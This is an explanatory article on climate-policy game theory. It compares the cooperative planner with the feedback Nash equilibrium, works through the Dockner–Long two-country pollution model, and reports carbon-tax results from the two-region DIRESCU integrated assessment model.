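# Feedback Nash Equilibrium and the Cooperative Planner in Regional Climate-Policy Games

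## What is a regional climate-policy game, and what are its two standard solutions?

A regional climate-policy game is a mathematical model in which several regions share one atmosphere but set their own climate policies each year. Each region decides how far to cut its emissions, how much to spend on protection against warming, and how much of its income to save. Economists often solve such a model in two ways. The first solution assumes a cooperative planner, a single decision-maker who sets policy everywhere to maximize the combined welfare of all regions. The second is a feedback Nash equilibrium, a set of policy rules, one for each region, in which no region could do better by changing only its own rule. The difference between the carbon prices in the two solutions is an estimate of how far self-interested policy falls short of the joint optimum.

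### Why carbon dioxide builds up

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, which means its harm depends on how much has accumulated in the air, and each year's emissions add to that stock. The Global Carbon Project projects in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* that people will emit about 43.3 billion metric tons of it in 2026, including 38.2 billion from fossil fuels. Over the past six decades, an average of 44% of what people emitted each year stayed in the air, while plants, soils and oceans absorbed the rest, as Allan, Arias and colleagues report in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. By 2024 the concentration had reached 423.9 parts per million, the highest level in 800,000 years according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026).

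Accumulated carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere slowly. Duke University's *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023) estimates that if net emissions stopped, about half of the final year's carbon dioxide would be gone after about 30 years, and the other half would take far longer. This does not contradict the 44%, because oceans and forests absorb carbon dioxide from the whole accumulated excess each year, not just from that year's emissions. Methane has an atmospheric lifetime of about nine years, whereas carbon dioxide, once emitted, affects the climate indefinitely, according to *The state of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere using global observations* (Tarasova, Lan and colleagues, 2026).

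Carbon dioxide also spreads around the globe, so a ton emitted in Ohio and a ton emitted in Jakarta add equally to the atmospheric stock that affects every region. A region that cuts emissions pays the whole cost of the cut but shares the benefit, which lasts for decades, with every other region. This gives each region an incentive to free-ride, which means leaving emission cuts to others while sharing in their benefit.

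### The parts of the game

The players are regions, and the models treat each one as if it had a single government with a single aim. The modeller chooses the number of regions. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (Cai, Brock and colleagues, 2019) splits the world in two at latitude 30° north. RICE, a family of regional models that grew out of work by the economist William Nordhaus, has had versions with six, twelve and up to sixteen regions.

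A state variable is a quantity that carries over from one period to the next, such as the capital stock, the carbon in the air or the temperature. The state variables describe everything about the present that matters for the future. Nordhaus's single-region model DICE has six: capital, the carbon in the atmosphere, upper ocean and deep ocean, and the temperatures of the air and ocean. The two-region model of Cai and colleagues has eleven. It adds a second capital stock, a second regional air temperature, the sea level, and two variables for a tipping event. A tipping event is an abrupt and irreversible change in the climate, and its probability rises with temperature. One of the two variables records whether the event has happened, and the other records how much damage it has done so far.

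A region's controls are the choices it makes each period. The emission control rate is the share of its industrial emissions that it prevents. The adaptation rate is the share of climate damage that it avoids by spending on protection such as sea walls or air conditioning. If warming would otherwise take about 4% of a region's output, an adaptation rate of one quarter reduces the loss to about 3%. The region also chooses how much to consume, and it invests the output that remains after consumption and the costs of mitigation and adaptation. Emission cuts benefit every region, while adaptation protects only the region that undertakes it and does not change the carbon stock.

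Transition laws are the equations that turn today's state and today's controls into tomorrow's state. Next year's capital is this year's capital, less wear (10% a year in the model of Cai and colleagues), plus investment. Next year's atmospheric carbon is what remains after exchange with the ocean, plus new emissions from all regions. More carbon traps more heat, heat raises temperature, and temperature lowers output through a damage function. This last link closes the loop between climate and economy, and a model that contains the whole loop is an integrated assessment model. (Some models that go by the name leave the damage link out, but a policy game needs it.)

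Finally, each region's payoff is its welfare over time, with later years counting for less. Welfare in a year depends on consumption per person and on population. The discount factor, β, is the weight on next year's welfare relative to this year's. DICE uses 0.985, while Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for 0.999, as Cai (2025) recounts in the review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. Welfare a century from now gets about 22% of the weight of present welfare under the first figure and about 90% under the second. Because a ton of carbon dioxide does its harm over a similar period, Stern's choice leads to a much higher carbon price, whether or not regions cooperate.

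### The cooperative planner

Write x for the list of state variables, aᵢ for the controls of region i, and uᵢ for that region's welfare in the current period. With n regions, the planner's problem is then:

V(x) = max over a₁, …, aₙ of { ω₁u₁ + … + ωₙuₙ + β E[V(x′)] },

where x′ = f(x, a₁, …, aₙ, ε).

This is a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. V is the value function: the best discounted welfare that the planner can expect from state x onward. The word "max" covers every region's controls at once, since the planner sets all of them. The ω terms are welfare weights, the importance that the planner gives to each region in the sum. Next comes the future. The function f stands for the transition laws, x′ is next period's state, and ε is chance, for example whether a tipping event strikes this year. E takes the average over what chance may bring, and β discounts it. (Models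 that treat attitudes to risk more carefully put a risk-adjusted average in place of the plain one.)

The equation splits a problem spanning several hundred years into one-year problems. The planner weighs welfare now against V, the value of the state that today's choices leave behind. V captures everything about later years that matters for today's choice. Although V appears on both sides of the equation, modellers can solve for it by fixing a distant final year, approximating the value of each possible state in that year, and working backward one year at a time. Cai and colleagues start from 2315 and work back to 2015.

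No world authority can set carbon taxes in every region, let alone move capital between regions for the common good, so the planner's solution serves as a benchmark for other outcomes. Cai and colleagues call it a "polar solution" because "there are very few unselfish sovereigns in the real world". The benchmark also depends on value judgements, because somebody has to choose the weights on utility. Cai and colleagues add up the utility of everyone alive, while RICE puts explicit weights on regional utilities.

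### The feedback Nash equilibrium

Without the planner, each region has a value function of its own:

Vᵢ(x) = max over aᵢ of { uᵢ + β E[Vᵢ(x′)] },

where x′ = f(x, aᵢ, g₋ᵢ(x), ε).

Each region has its own equation of this form, in which region i now counts only its own welfare and chooses only its own controls. The symbol g₋ᵢ(x) stands for the policy rules of all the other regions. A policy rule assigns an action to every possible state, specifying how much to emit and how much to protect for each combination of temperature, atmospheric carbon and capital. The rules form an equilibrium when each region's rule solves that region's equation in every state, given the other regions' rules.

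Each region's solution depends on the other's, so the equations must be solved together. In the two-region model, each region chooses consumption, an emission control rate and an adaptation rate, which gives six equations in six unknowns at every state in every year.

Region i takes the other regions' *rules* as given, which is a weaker assumption than taking their *emissions* as given. If region i's choices today change next year's carbon stock, the other regions will act differently next year, and Vᵢ accounts for this response. The response creates the strategic effect, in which a region reduces its effort further because its own cuts lead other regions to emit more later.

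Economists also call this solution a Markov perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that each region's actions depend only on the current state, not on how the world reached it. A region therefore cannot punish a neighbour for breaking a promise, as real governments sometimes do, unless the breach has changed one of the state variables. "Perfect" means that the regions' rules remain an equilibrium from any state onward, including states that nobody expected to reach.

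### Rules against fixed paths

The main alternative is the open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each region commits at the start to a schedule of emissions by year. Each schedule is the best reply to the other regions' schedules and does not change with later states.

Open-loop and feedback strategies respond differently when the carbon stock is not what the regions expected. Suppose two regions both expect 980 billion tons of carbon in the atmosphere in 2040, and each plans to emit 5 billion tons then (the numbers are invented). Before 2040, thawing permafrost unexpectedly releases 20 billion tons, raising the stock to 1,000 billion. Under open-loop strategies, each region still emits 5 billion tons, because its schedule depends only on the date. Under feedback strategies, each region's emissions depend on the current stock. If the rule is to emit 5 billion tons, less 0.01 tons for every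 ton by which the stock exceeds 980 billion, each region emits 4.8 billion. If forests had instead absorbed 20 billion tons more than expected, each would have emitted 5.2 billion.

The downward slope of that rule has a basis in theory. In a standard pollution game between identical countries, de Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, derives an equilibrium in which every country's emissions fall in a straight line as the stock rises. (A differential game is a dynamic game in continuous time.)

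After the permafrost surprise, the old schedule is no longer best for either region. In a model where each further ton does more harm than the last, a region that could reconsider would cut its emissions below 5 billion tons even if the other held to its plan. Most researchers prefer feedback rules mainly for this reason. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, describe the open-loop equilibrium as weakly time-consistent and the feedback equilibrium as strongly so. No region wants to leave its open-loop path as long as events run exactly to plan, but under feedback rules no region wants to deviate even after a surprise.

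Even without uncertainty, the choice between a schedule and a rule can change the outcome of a game, though it makes no difference for a lone planner. De Zeeuw shows why with a toy example from 1969, in which two players each try to minimize their own costs over two rounds. If both commit in advance to a plan for both rounds, their costs are 3 and 2. If each can instead observe the state after the first round and choose again, that outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The first player can make a different opening move, leading to a state where the second player's best reply brings the first player's total cost down to 2. Against an opponent bound to a fixed plan, the same move would have led to a cost of 4. The second player then has reason to change its opening move too, and both end up with a cost of 4. The ability to respond changes what each player can gain by influencing the state, and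 in this example it leaves both worse off.

The difference between open-loop and feedback equilibria matters more in some models than in others. In *A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms* (2025), where a cartel and many small firms extract a resource, the two equilibria produce the same extraction over time. Cai warns that an open-loop solution can be fairly close to its feedback counterpart in some cases and far from it in others. It is therefore risky to use an open-loop carbon price in place of a feedback one unless someone has computed both.

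Many researchers nevertheless compute only the open-loop version because it is much easier. They guess an emissions path for every region, solve each region's problem with the other paths held fixed, blend the new answers with the old guesses, and repeat until the paths stop moving. Each round consists of ordinary optimisation problems. A feedback equilibrium requires computing the value of every state that might occur, including states that are never reached. With ten continuous state variables and ten grid points each, that would be ten billion combinations per year. Cai and colleagues avoided the full grid by fitting polynomials to the value functions, but they still needed a supercomputer.

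Open-loop strategies have a justification besides convenience. De Zeeuw points out that monitoring the state and revising policy has costs, and where those costs are high, a fixed plan may be the better description. Cai interprets the open-loop solution as an agreement in which regions commit at the outset to a future path of emissions. He links the feedback solution to the Paris Agreement, under which countries offer national targets voluntarily. The link to Paris seems fair, if loose. The targets look like fixed schedules, but governments revise them every few years and nobody can hold them to the old ones.

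### Carbon prices and their units

A carbon tax is a charge on each ton of emissions, and a regional carbon tax is one that a region sets on its own emissions. A firm that owes 30 dollars per ton will make every cut that costs less than 30 dollars per ton and pay the tax on its remaining emissions. Economists call the tax Pigouvian when it makes emitters bear the harm they would otherwise ignore. *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) derives such a tax for a game between many locations and shows how it closes the gap between the equilibrium and the social optimum.

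To set the tax, a decision-maker needs the social cost of carbon: the money value, discounted to the present, of the future harm from one more ton of emissions. It follows directly from the value function. With M for atmospheric carbon and K for capital,

social cost of carbon = − (∂V/∂M) / (∂V/∂K).

The numerator is the change in welfare from one more ton in the air. This change is normally negative, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The denominator is the change in welfare from one more dollar of capital. Dividing the numerator by the denominator converts the welfare change into dollars per ton.

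The numerator of the formula measures harm to every region if it uses the planner's value function V, but only harm to region i if it uses that region's own Vᵢ. Cai and colleagues define a regional social cost of carbon in both ways, and in each solution it equals the region's optimal carbon tax, unless the emission control rate has hit a limit (a region that already emits nothing cannot cut further). The planner's figure can still differ between regions, because a dollar of capital may be worth more in one place than in another. Nordhaus uses the same term for the damage within one region from an extra ton emitted anywhere. His regional figures add up to the global social cost of carbon, while the planner's do not, because each of them already includes the harm to the whole world.

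Cai and colleagues quote prices per ton of carbon, while most public debate uses tons of carbon dioxide. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule has a mass of 44, so burning a ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. Multiplying a price per ton of carbon by 12/44, or roughly 0.27, gives the price per ton of carbon dioxide. For example, a tax of 110 dollars per ton of carbon equals a tax of 30 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

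## Why does a region acting alone set a lower carbon price?

A region acting alone has two reasons to set a lower carbon price than a cooperative planner would. It counts only the harm that its emissions do at home, and it expects other regions to emit more if it emits less. Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, built a model that contains both reasons and is still small enough to solve by hand. (It first appeared as a working paper in Vienna; the journal version followed in 1993.)

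### Two countries and one stock

In the model, two identical countries produce a good and pollute a shared atmosphere in the process. Country i's payoff in a year is

AEᵢ − ½Eᵢ² − ½sP²,

where Eᵢ is its emissions and P is the stock of pollution. The first two terms are the benefit of emitting, which comes from the output that emissions make possible. One more unit of emissions adds A − Eᵢ to this benefit, so the gain shrinks as emissions grow and disappears when Eᵢ reaches A. The last term is damage. Because it depends on the square of the stock, each further unit of pollution does more harm than the one before, and at stock P one more unit costs each country sP a year.

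The stock changes according to

dP/dt = E₁ + E₂ − kP,

where k is the share of the stock that natural processes remove each year. Both countries discount the future at rate r.

Governments in this model choose emissions directly, but each emissions level corresponds to a carbon tax. Firms emit until the benefit of one more unit equals the tax, so a government that wants emissions of E must set a tax of A − E.

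The model leaves out capital, temperature and adaptation, so it has only one state variable. Dockner and Long also chose quadratic functions for convenience, since a feedback equilibrium has an explicit solution only in special cases. Assuming identical countries is a bigger restriction, because a country that differs enough from the others may set a higher carbon price without cooperation than with it.

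For a worked example, let A = 100, r = k = 0.05 and s = 0.0025. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, so the resulting taxes are not estimates of what a real carbon tax should be. With no policy, each country emits 100 units a year, and the stock grows until it reaches 4,000, where nature removes the combined 200 units each year.

### The planner's solution

The planner maximizes the sum of the two payoffs. Let W(P) be the planner's value function. Time runs continuously here, so the Bellman equation looks a little different from the yearly version:

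rW(P) = max over E₁, E₂ of { A(E₁ + E₂) − ½(E₁² + E₂²) − sP² + W′(P)(E₁ + E₂ − kP) }.

The equation works like the pricing of a share. Interest on the value W, at rate r, must equal the current payoff (the dividend) plus the gain or loss in W as the pollution stock changes. W′(P), the effect of one more unit of pollution on joint welfare, is negative.

One more unit of emissions in either country brings a benefit of A − E now and a loss of −W′(P) later. The planner raises emissions until the two are equal, which gives a tax of

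A − E = −W′(P)

in both countries. This is the social cost of carbon again. The division by the value of capital drops out because the model has no capital and measures benefits and damage in the same unit.

To find W, guess that it is quadratic: W(P) = −½aP² − bP − c, with a, b and c still unknown. The tax is then b + aP, and each country emits A − b − aP. After substitution, both sides of the Bellman equation are quadratic in P. They have to agree at every stock, so their coefficients must match:

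a² + (k + r/2)a = s and b = 2Aa / (r + k + 2a).

The first equation has one positive and one negative root. Dockner and Long take the positive one, since the negative one would send the stock away from its steady state. With the example's numbers, a is 0.025 and b is 33.3, so the planner's tax is

33.3 + 0.025P.

The stock stops changing when the two countries together emit as much as nature removes, or 2(66.7 − 0.025P) = 0.05P. This gives a steady-state stock of 1,333, one third of the level without policy. At that stock, the tax is 66.7 and each country emits 33.3 units.

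The planner's steady-state tax can also be found without the value function. At a stock of 1,333, one more unit does 3.33 of harm a year to each country, or 6.67 in all. The unit decays by 5% a year and discounting takes off another 5%, so the present value of the harm falls by 10% a year. The total is ten times the first year's harm, or 66.7. The general formula for this tax is 2sP / (r + k).

### Ignoring the harm to others

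In the open-loop equilibrium, each country takes the other's schedule as given and weighs costs and benefits much as the planner does, but counts only half of the damage. Its tax at date t is the present value of the future harm to itself from one more unit:

τ(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−(r + k)(u − t)) sP(u) du.

The planner's tax follows the same formula with 2s in place of s. For a given path of the stock, a country acting alone therefore sets half the planner's tax. De Zeeuw solves the game for N identical countries, where the fraction is 1/N.

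In steady state the integral reduces to sP / (r + k), which is 0.025P in the example. Combining this with the condition 2(100 − τ) = 0.05P gives a stock of 2,000 and a tax of 50.0.

Each country's tax of 50.0 is three quarters of the planner's 66.7, rather than half, because the two taxes apply at different pollution stocks. Low taxes let pollution build up, and each unit does more harm at a higher stock, so the self-interested tax rises. If the stock stayed at 2,000 permanently, one more unit would do 100 in total harm to the two countries, twice the tax that each charges. Comparing carbon prices with and without cooperation can therefore understate how much harm the countries ignore.

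This first cause does not depend on quadratic functions. Long (1992), in *Pollution Control*, assumed only that the benefit of emissions rises at a decreasing rate and that damage rises at a constant or increasing rate. Under his planner, the benefit of the last unit emitted equals the sum of both countries' marginal damages, divided by r + k. In the open-loop equilibrium, each country equates that benefit with only its own marginal damage, divided by r + k. Identical countries therefore always emit more in the open-loop steady state than under the planner. Long points out that the planner's condition extends over time the rule that a society should supply a public good, such as a park, until the cost of a little more equals the total everyone would pay for it.

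### The strategic effect

In the feedback equilibrium, country 2 follows a rule, E₂(P), and country 1's value function V satisfies

rV(P) = max over E₁ of { AE₁ − ½E₁² − ½sP² + V′(P)(E₁ + E₂(P) − kP) }.

The best choice again sets the tax equal to the loss from one more unit of stock, so A − E₁ = −V′(P), but this time the loss is country 1's alone. Guess a quadratic value function as before, so that the tax is b + aP. By symmetry, country 2 uses the same rule and emits A − b − aP. Substituting and matching coefficients gives

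3a² + (2k + r)a = s and b = 2Aa / (r + k + 3a).

In the example, a is 0.0132 and b is 18.9, so each country's tax is

18.9 + 0.0132P.

In the feedback equilibrium, the steady-state stock is 2,124 and the steady-state tax is 46.9. The tax is lower than in the open-loop equilibrium even though the stock is higher. A country acting alone also adjusts its tax less than the planner does when the stock changes. If a shock added 100 units to the stock, the country would raise its tax by 1.3, while the planner would raise it by 2.5.

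The extra fall from 50.0 to 46.9 comes from country 2's response. Suppose country 1 emits 100 units less than planned in one year and otherwise keeps to its plan. This lowers the stock, so country 2, following its rule, sets a lower tax and emits more. Its emissions rise by about 1.3 units in the first year afterward. The increase shrinks each year but adds up to about 21 units over the decades, so country 1 bears the cost of a 100-unit cut while country 2 offsets about a fifth of it.

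Country 2 emits more because each unit does less harm when there is less pollution in the air, not because it wants to punish anyone. Dockner and Long likewise describe the clean air that one country provides as a public good, which its neighbour takes advantage of by producing more. De Zeeuw points out that a country that emits an extra unit can expect the others to offset part of it by emitting less, so the extra unit does less harm to the country that emits it. Since every country reasons this way, they all emit more.

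Differentiating the Bellman equation shows how this changes the tax. In steady state,

τ = sP / (r + k + a).

The open-loop formula has r + k in the denominator, and the feedback formula adds a. For country 1, the neighbour's response has the same effect as faster natural decay. In the example, a unit of pollution shrinks by 5% a year through natural decay and another 1.3% through the neighbour's reaction, so avoiding it is worth less. The denominator rises from 0.1 to 0.113, which lowers the tax by about 12% at any given steady-state stock. With N countries the extra term is (N − 1)a, which is always positive, so the feedback steady-state stock always exceeds the open-loop one. De Zeeuw reaches the same ranking by comparing the two stocks directly.

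The strategic effect depends on each additional unit of pollution doing more harm as the stock grows. If every unit did the same harm whatever the stock, a country would have no reason to adjust its emissions to the stock. The rule would be flat, a would be zero, and the open-loop and feedback taxes would be equal, but the first cause would remain in full. The effect also weakens for pollutants that disappear quickly, because a larger k both raises the denominator and makes the rules flatter. Carbon dioxide is close to the opposite case because it lasts for a very long time.

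Long analyses a related case in which one country can commit to its whole emissions schedule before the other chooses. The leader knows that a dirtier atmosphere will push the follower to cut emissions, so it emits more than in the open-loop equilibrium, and the follower emits less. The follower's reduction is smaller than the leader's increase, so the stock ends up higher. With the numbers used above, Long's conditions give a steady-state tax of 36.4 for the leader and 54.5 for the follower, with a stock of 2,182. The leader must be able to bind itself to its schedule, because it may later want to depart from it.

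### How much each cause contributes

The table compares the outcomes in the example. Welfare is each country's discounted total, starting from a clean atmosphere.

| | No policy | Feedback equilibrium | Open-loop equilibrium | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax at the start | 0 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Tax after 10 years | 0 | 33.9 | 37.1 | 54.4 |
| Tax in steady state | 0 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
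| Emissions per country in steady state | 100 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Stock in steady state | 4,000 | 2,124 | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| Welfare per country | −33,300 | 35,100 | 37,900 | 44,400 |

In steady state, the feedback tax is 19.8 below the planner's. Ignoring the harm to the other country accounts for 16.7 of this gap, and the strategic effect accounts for the other 3.1. The strategic effect makes up about 16% of the tax gap but about 30% of the welfare gap (2,800 out of 9,300), because each further cut in a tax that is already too low reduces welfare by more than the last.

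In the feedback equilibrium, self-interest alone leads the two countries to adopt enough policy to get 88% of the planner's welfare gain over no policy. The share is this high largely because there are only two countries, and each bears half of the harm it causes.

The division between the two causes is not a constant. It shifts a good deal when the damage coefficient s or the discount rate changes:

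| | Planner's tax | Open-loop tax | Feedback tax | Share of the gap due to the strategic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 66.7 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 16% |
| Damage four times as large | 88.9 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 39% |
| Damage one quarter as large | 33.3 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 4% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 76.9 | 62.5 | 56.9 | 28% |

When damage is severe, emissions respond strongly to the stock, so each country can expect its neighbour to offset more of what it emits. The severe case also shows that a carbon price is an incomplete measure of the problem. The feedback tax is 84% of the planner's, but the stock is 1,026 instead of the planner's 444.

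A lower discount rate raises all three taxes because most of the harm from a unit of pollution comes later. It also gives more weight to the neighbour's response, which happens over decades. Governments that care more about the future would therefore set higher carbon prices without closing the gap between the planner's tax and their own. In the example, the gap widens slightly, from 19.8 to 20.1.

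### More than two countries

At about the same time as Dockner and Long, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw studied open-loop and feedback equilibria in a game of this kind in *A differential game of international pollution control* (1991). They returned to the subject a year later in *International Aspects Of Pollution Control*. They also found that the steady-state stock is lowest under the planner, higher in the open-loop equilibrium and highest in the linear feedback equilibrium.

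In their 1992 model, the stock depends on the average of all countries' emissions, so each country has less influence on it when the same world contains more countries. The planner's solution doesn't change. If ten countries replace the two in the example, the planner's tax is still 66.7 and its stock 1,333, but the open-loop tax falls from 50.0 to 16.7 and the feedback tax from 46.9 to 15.9. The stock in the feedback equilibrium is then 3,363, not far below the 4,000 that would result from no policy.

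With ten countries, nearly all of the gap comes from each country ignoring the harm its emissions do to the others, and the strategic effect accounts for only about 1.5%. Each country has nine neighbours who might respond to a cut, but their taxes are already low and barely change with the stock, so they have little restraint left to relax. Dividing the world into more countries therefore greatly increases the ignored harm and leaves less room for the strategic effect.

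### Why the planner's outcome is not an equilibrium

Both countries in the original example would be better off under the planner's rule, but if they agreed to follow it, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

Suppose the world has settled at the planner's steady state, with a stock of 1,333 and a tax of 66.7 in each country. If both countries keep to the planner's rule, each will have welfare of about 11,100 from then on. This is less than the 44,400 in the table, which assumes a clean atmosphere at the start. One more unit of emissions is worth 66.7 to country 1. The harm to country 1 from that unit would be 33.3 if country 2's emissions stayed fixed, but only about 26.7 if country 2 keeps to the planner's rule, because that rule makes country 2 cut emissions when the stock rises.

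Country 1's best reply to the planner's rule is to lower its tax immediately from 66.7 to about 30, which roughly doubles its emissions. The stock begins to climb toward 1,754. Country 2, still following the rule, raises its tax from 66.7 to 77.2 and cuts its emissions by almost a third, from 33.3 to 22.8. Country 1's welfare rises to about 24,500, and country 2's falls to about −18,300. The planner's rule benefits a country that breaks it, because the country still following it offsets part of the extra emissions at its own expense.

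Country 2 would have no reason to keep following the planner's rule while country 1 defects. If both countries drop the rule and play the feedback equilibrium from the same starting stock, each ends up with about −1,800. That is far better for country 2 than following the rule alone, but far worse for both than if neither had defected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Dockner and Long describe the cooperative outcome as "Pareto-efficient but not an equilibrium", meaning that no alternative would make one country better off without hurting the other, yet each country has an incentive to leave it.

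Sustaining the planner's outcome requires another mechanism, such as a binding agreement or a trigger strategy. Under a trigger strategy, each country cooperates as long as the other does and switches to its non-cooperative policy after a breach. The threat works only if carrying it out is in the interest of the country that makes it. A trigger strategy is not a feedback rule, because it depends on past behaviour. Dockner and Long also show that, at low discount rates, nonlinear emission rules can bring the long-run stock close to the planner's without such threats. De Zeeuw (2018), in *Dynamic Games of International Pollution Control*, reports that a nonlinear feedback equilibrium can do better than the open-loop one.

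## How much lower are carbon taxes in a calibrated model?

The two-country example shows why self-interested carbon taxes are lower than the planner's, but its numbers are too simplified to estimate the gap. Cai and colleagues estimated it with DIRESCU (Dynamic Integration of Regional Economy and Spatial Climate under Uncertainty), an integrated assessment model that they fitted to past temperatures, climate projections and the economic projections of RICE. In their main case, each region's initial tax in the feedback equilibrium is less than half the planner's. The ratio depends a good deal on whether the planner can also move capital between regions.

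The 2018 version of *Climate Policy under Cooperation and Competition between Regions with Spatial Heat Transport*, by Cai, Brock and colleagues, presented the model with only a planner. The 2019 revision added the feedback equilibrium.

### Two regions and the heat between them

DIRESCU splits the world at latitude 30° north. The North includes Europe, Russia, Japan and most of the United States, and the Tropic-South is everything south of that line. In 2015, the starting year, the North has 146 trillion dollars of capital and the Tropic-South has 77 trillion. These two capital stocks are state variables, and the model's other nine describe carbon, temperature, sea level and the tipping event.

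RICE uses a single global temperature, so the two separate air temperatures are a large part of what is new in DIRESCU. The atmosphere carries heat and moisture from the tropics toward the poles, and high latitudes warm faster than the rest of the planet, a pattern that climate scientists call polar amplification. In DIRESCU, the amount of warming that moves north each year is

1.21T_S − 0.66T_N,

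where T_S and T_N are the warming since 1900 in the Tropic-South and the North. If both regions had warmed by 1°C, a little over half a degree would move north in a year. The flow shrinks as the North pulls ahead, and these coefficients imply that the North ends up warming about 1.8 times as much as the Tropic-South. By 2015 it had warmed by 1.36°C, against 0.77°C.

Warming in the North does harm far outside the region. It melts glaciers and Greenland's ice, which makes the sea rise faster everywhere, and in the model this rise is irreversible. It also thaws permafrost, which releases more carbon, and it makes the tipping event more likely.

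In DIRESCU, warming and sea level rise each reduce a region's output by a share that grows faster than the warming or the rise itself. The damage is still fairly mild. Cai and colleagues calculate that warming of 4.7°C would cost the Tropic-South only 9% of its output. They contrast this with an estimate by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in which a scenario with that much global warming costs the world 23% of its output in 2100 and the poorest 40% of countries 75%. DIRESCU also builds on the 2016 version of DICE, and Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, have since revised that model's carbon cycle and damage estimates. For both reasons, DIRESCU's tax levels are less reliable than the comparison between its two solutions.

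### The tipping event

The tipping event stands for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. Once the North has warmed by more than 1°C, the probability of a collapse in any one year is

p = 1 − exp(−0.00063(T_N − 1)).

The chance of the event is about 1 in 4,400 at the 2015 temperature and about 1 in 400 at 5°C of Northern warming. After it occurs, both regions lose another 0.3% of their output each year for 50 years, until the loss reaches 15%. The loss is permanent, and adaptation does not reduce it.

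These numbers come from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016), which models five interacting tipping points with likelihoods based on expert judgement.

### Attitudes to risk and time

In the usual welfare function, one number sets both people's aversion to risk and their reluctance to shift consumption between years. DIRESCU uses Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate the two. ψ measures willingness to shift consumption over time, and γ measures aversion to risk. Cai and colleagues set ψ to 1.5 and γ to 3.066. With the same ψ, the usual welfare function would require γ to equal 1/ψ, or about 0.67, which means much less aversion to risk.

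In the Bellman equation, a risk-adjusted average takes the place of the plain average over future outcomes:

(E[V^Θ])^(1/Θ), where Θ = (1 − γ) / (1 − 1/ψ) ≈ −6.2.

The negative exponent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 80, the plain average is 90 but the risk-adjusted average is about 86.

### Two formulas for the tax

Both taxes follow the earlier formula for the social cost of carbon, with the region's own capital in the denominator. The planner's tax in region i is

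τᵢ = −1000 × (∂V/∂M) / (∂V/∂Kᵢ),

and the tax in the feedback equilibrium is

τᵢ = −1000 × (∂Vᵢ/∂M) / (∂Vᵢ/∂Kᵢ).

The factor of 1,000 appears because the model counts carbon in billions of tons and capital in trillions of dollars.

The numerator of the planner's tax is the same for both regions, so the two taxes can differ only through the value of capital. An extra dollar adds more welfare in the poorer Tropic-South, so the same harm converts into fewer dollars there, and the tax is lower. If capital could move between regions at no cost, the planner would equalize its value across regions and the taxes would be equal. Brock and Xepapadeas (2016), in *Spatial Heat Transport, Polar Amplification and Climate Change Policy*, also conclude that poorer latitudes should pay less per unit of emissions than richer ones, contrary to the standard advice to set one price everywhere.

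### The initial taxes

The table gives the taxes in the first year, in dollars per ton of carbon.

| | Planner, North | Planner, Tropic-South | Equilibrium, North | Equilibrium, Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tipping risk | 454 | 318 | 185 | 152 |
| Without tipping risk | 198 | 137 | 90 | 67 |

With tipping risk, the equilibrium tax is 41% of the planner's tax in the North and 48% in the Tropic-South. Without that risk, the shares are 45% and 49%. The North's tax with tipping risk is about 124 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide under the planner and 50 dollars in the equilibrium.

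The gap in emission cuts is somewhat smaller than the gap in taxes. In DIRESCU, preventing the last ton of a region's industrial emissions initially costs about 1,710 dollars in the North and 2,190 in the Tropic-South, while the first tons cost very little. The model's cost formula implies that the planner's taxes would prevent about 44% of industrial emissions in the North and 30% in the Tropic-South in the first year. The equilibrium taxes are less than half as high but would prevent about 25% and 19%, which is more than half of the planner's reduction in each region.

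The North has the higher tax in both solutions, under the planner because capital has a lower value there, and in the equilibrium because the North's dollar losses are larger. The equilibrium ranking narrowly reverses without sea level rise and tipping risk, with taxes of 32 dollars in the North and 33 in the Tropic-South. Some other estimates also rank the regions the opposite way. According to *Contrasting suitability and ambition in regional carbon mitigation*, the social cost of carbon tends to be lower at high latitudes, where warming does less harm in the short run and may even bring gains.

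### What tipping risk changes

The risk of a collapse more than doubles the tax in both solutions, although a collapse is unlikely this century. Cai and colleagues simulated 10,000 possible futures and found that the probability of tipping before 2100 is 9.6% under the planner and 10.7% in the feedback equilibrium. The risk raises the tax this much because the loss is large and permanent, and because each extra ton of carbon slightly raises the probability of tipping in every later year.

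The two probabilities are close even though the taxes are far apart. Inverting the probability formula gives average Northern warming between 2015 and 2100 of about 2.9°C under the planner and about 3.1°C in the equilibrium. Carbon already in the air and the slow response of the ocean determine much of this century's warming, so most of the benefit from the planner's higher taxes comes later.

The planner also responds more strongly to tipping risk than regions do in the Nash equilibrium. By 2100, the planner's response leaves atmospheric carbon about 200 billion tons lower than it would be without the risk, compared with about 100 billion tons lower in the equilibrium.

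Once the collapse happens, the carbon tax falls sharply in both solutions. The part of the tax meant to prevent or delay the collapse no longer has a purpose, because the damage now follows a fixed schedule regardless of emissions. The initial taxes suggest how large this part is. In the North, tipping risk accounts for $256 of the planner's $454 initial tax and $95 of the $185 initial tax in the equilibrium.

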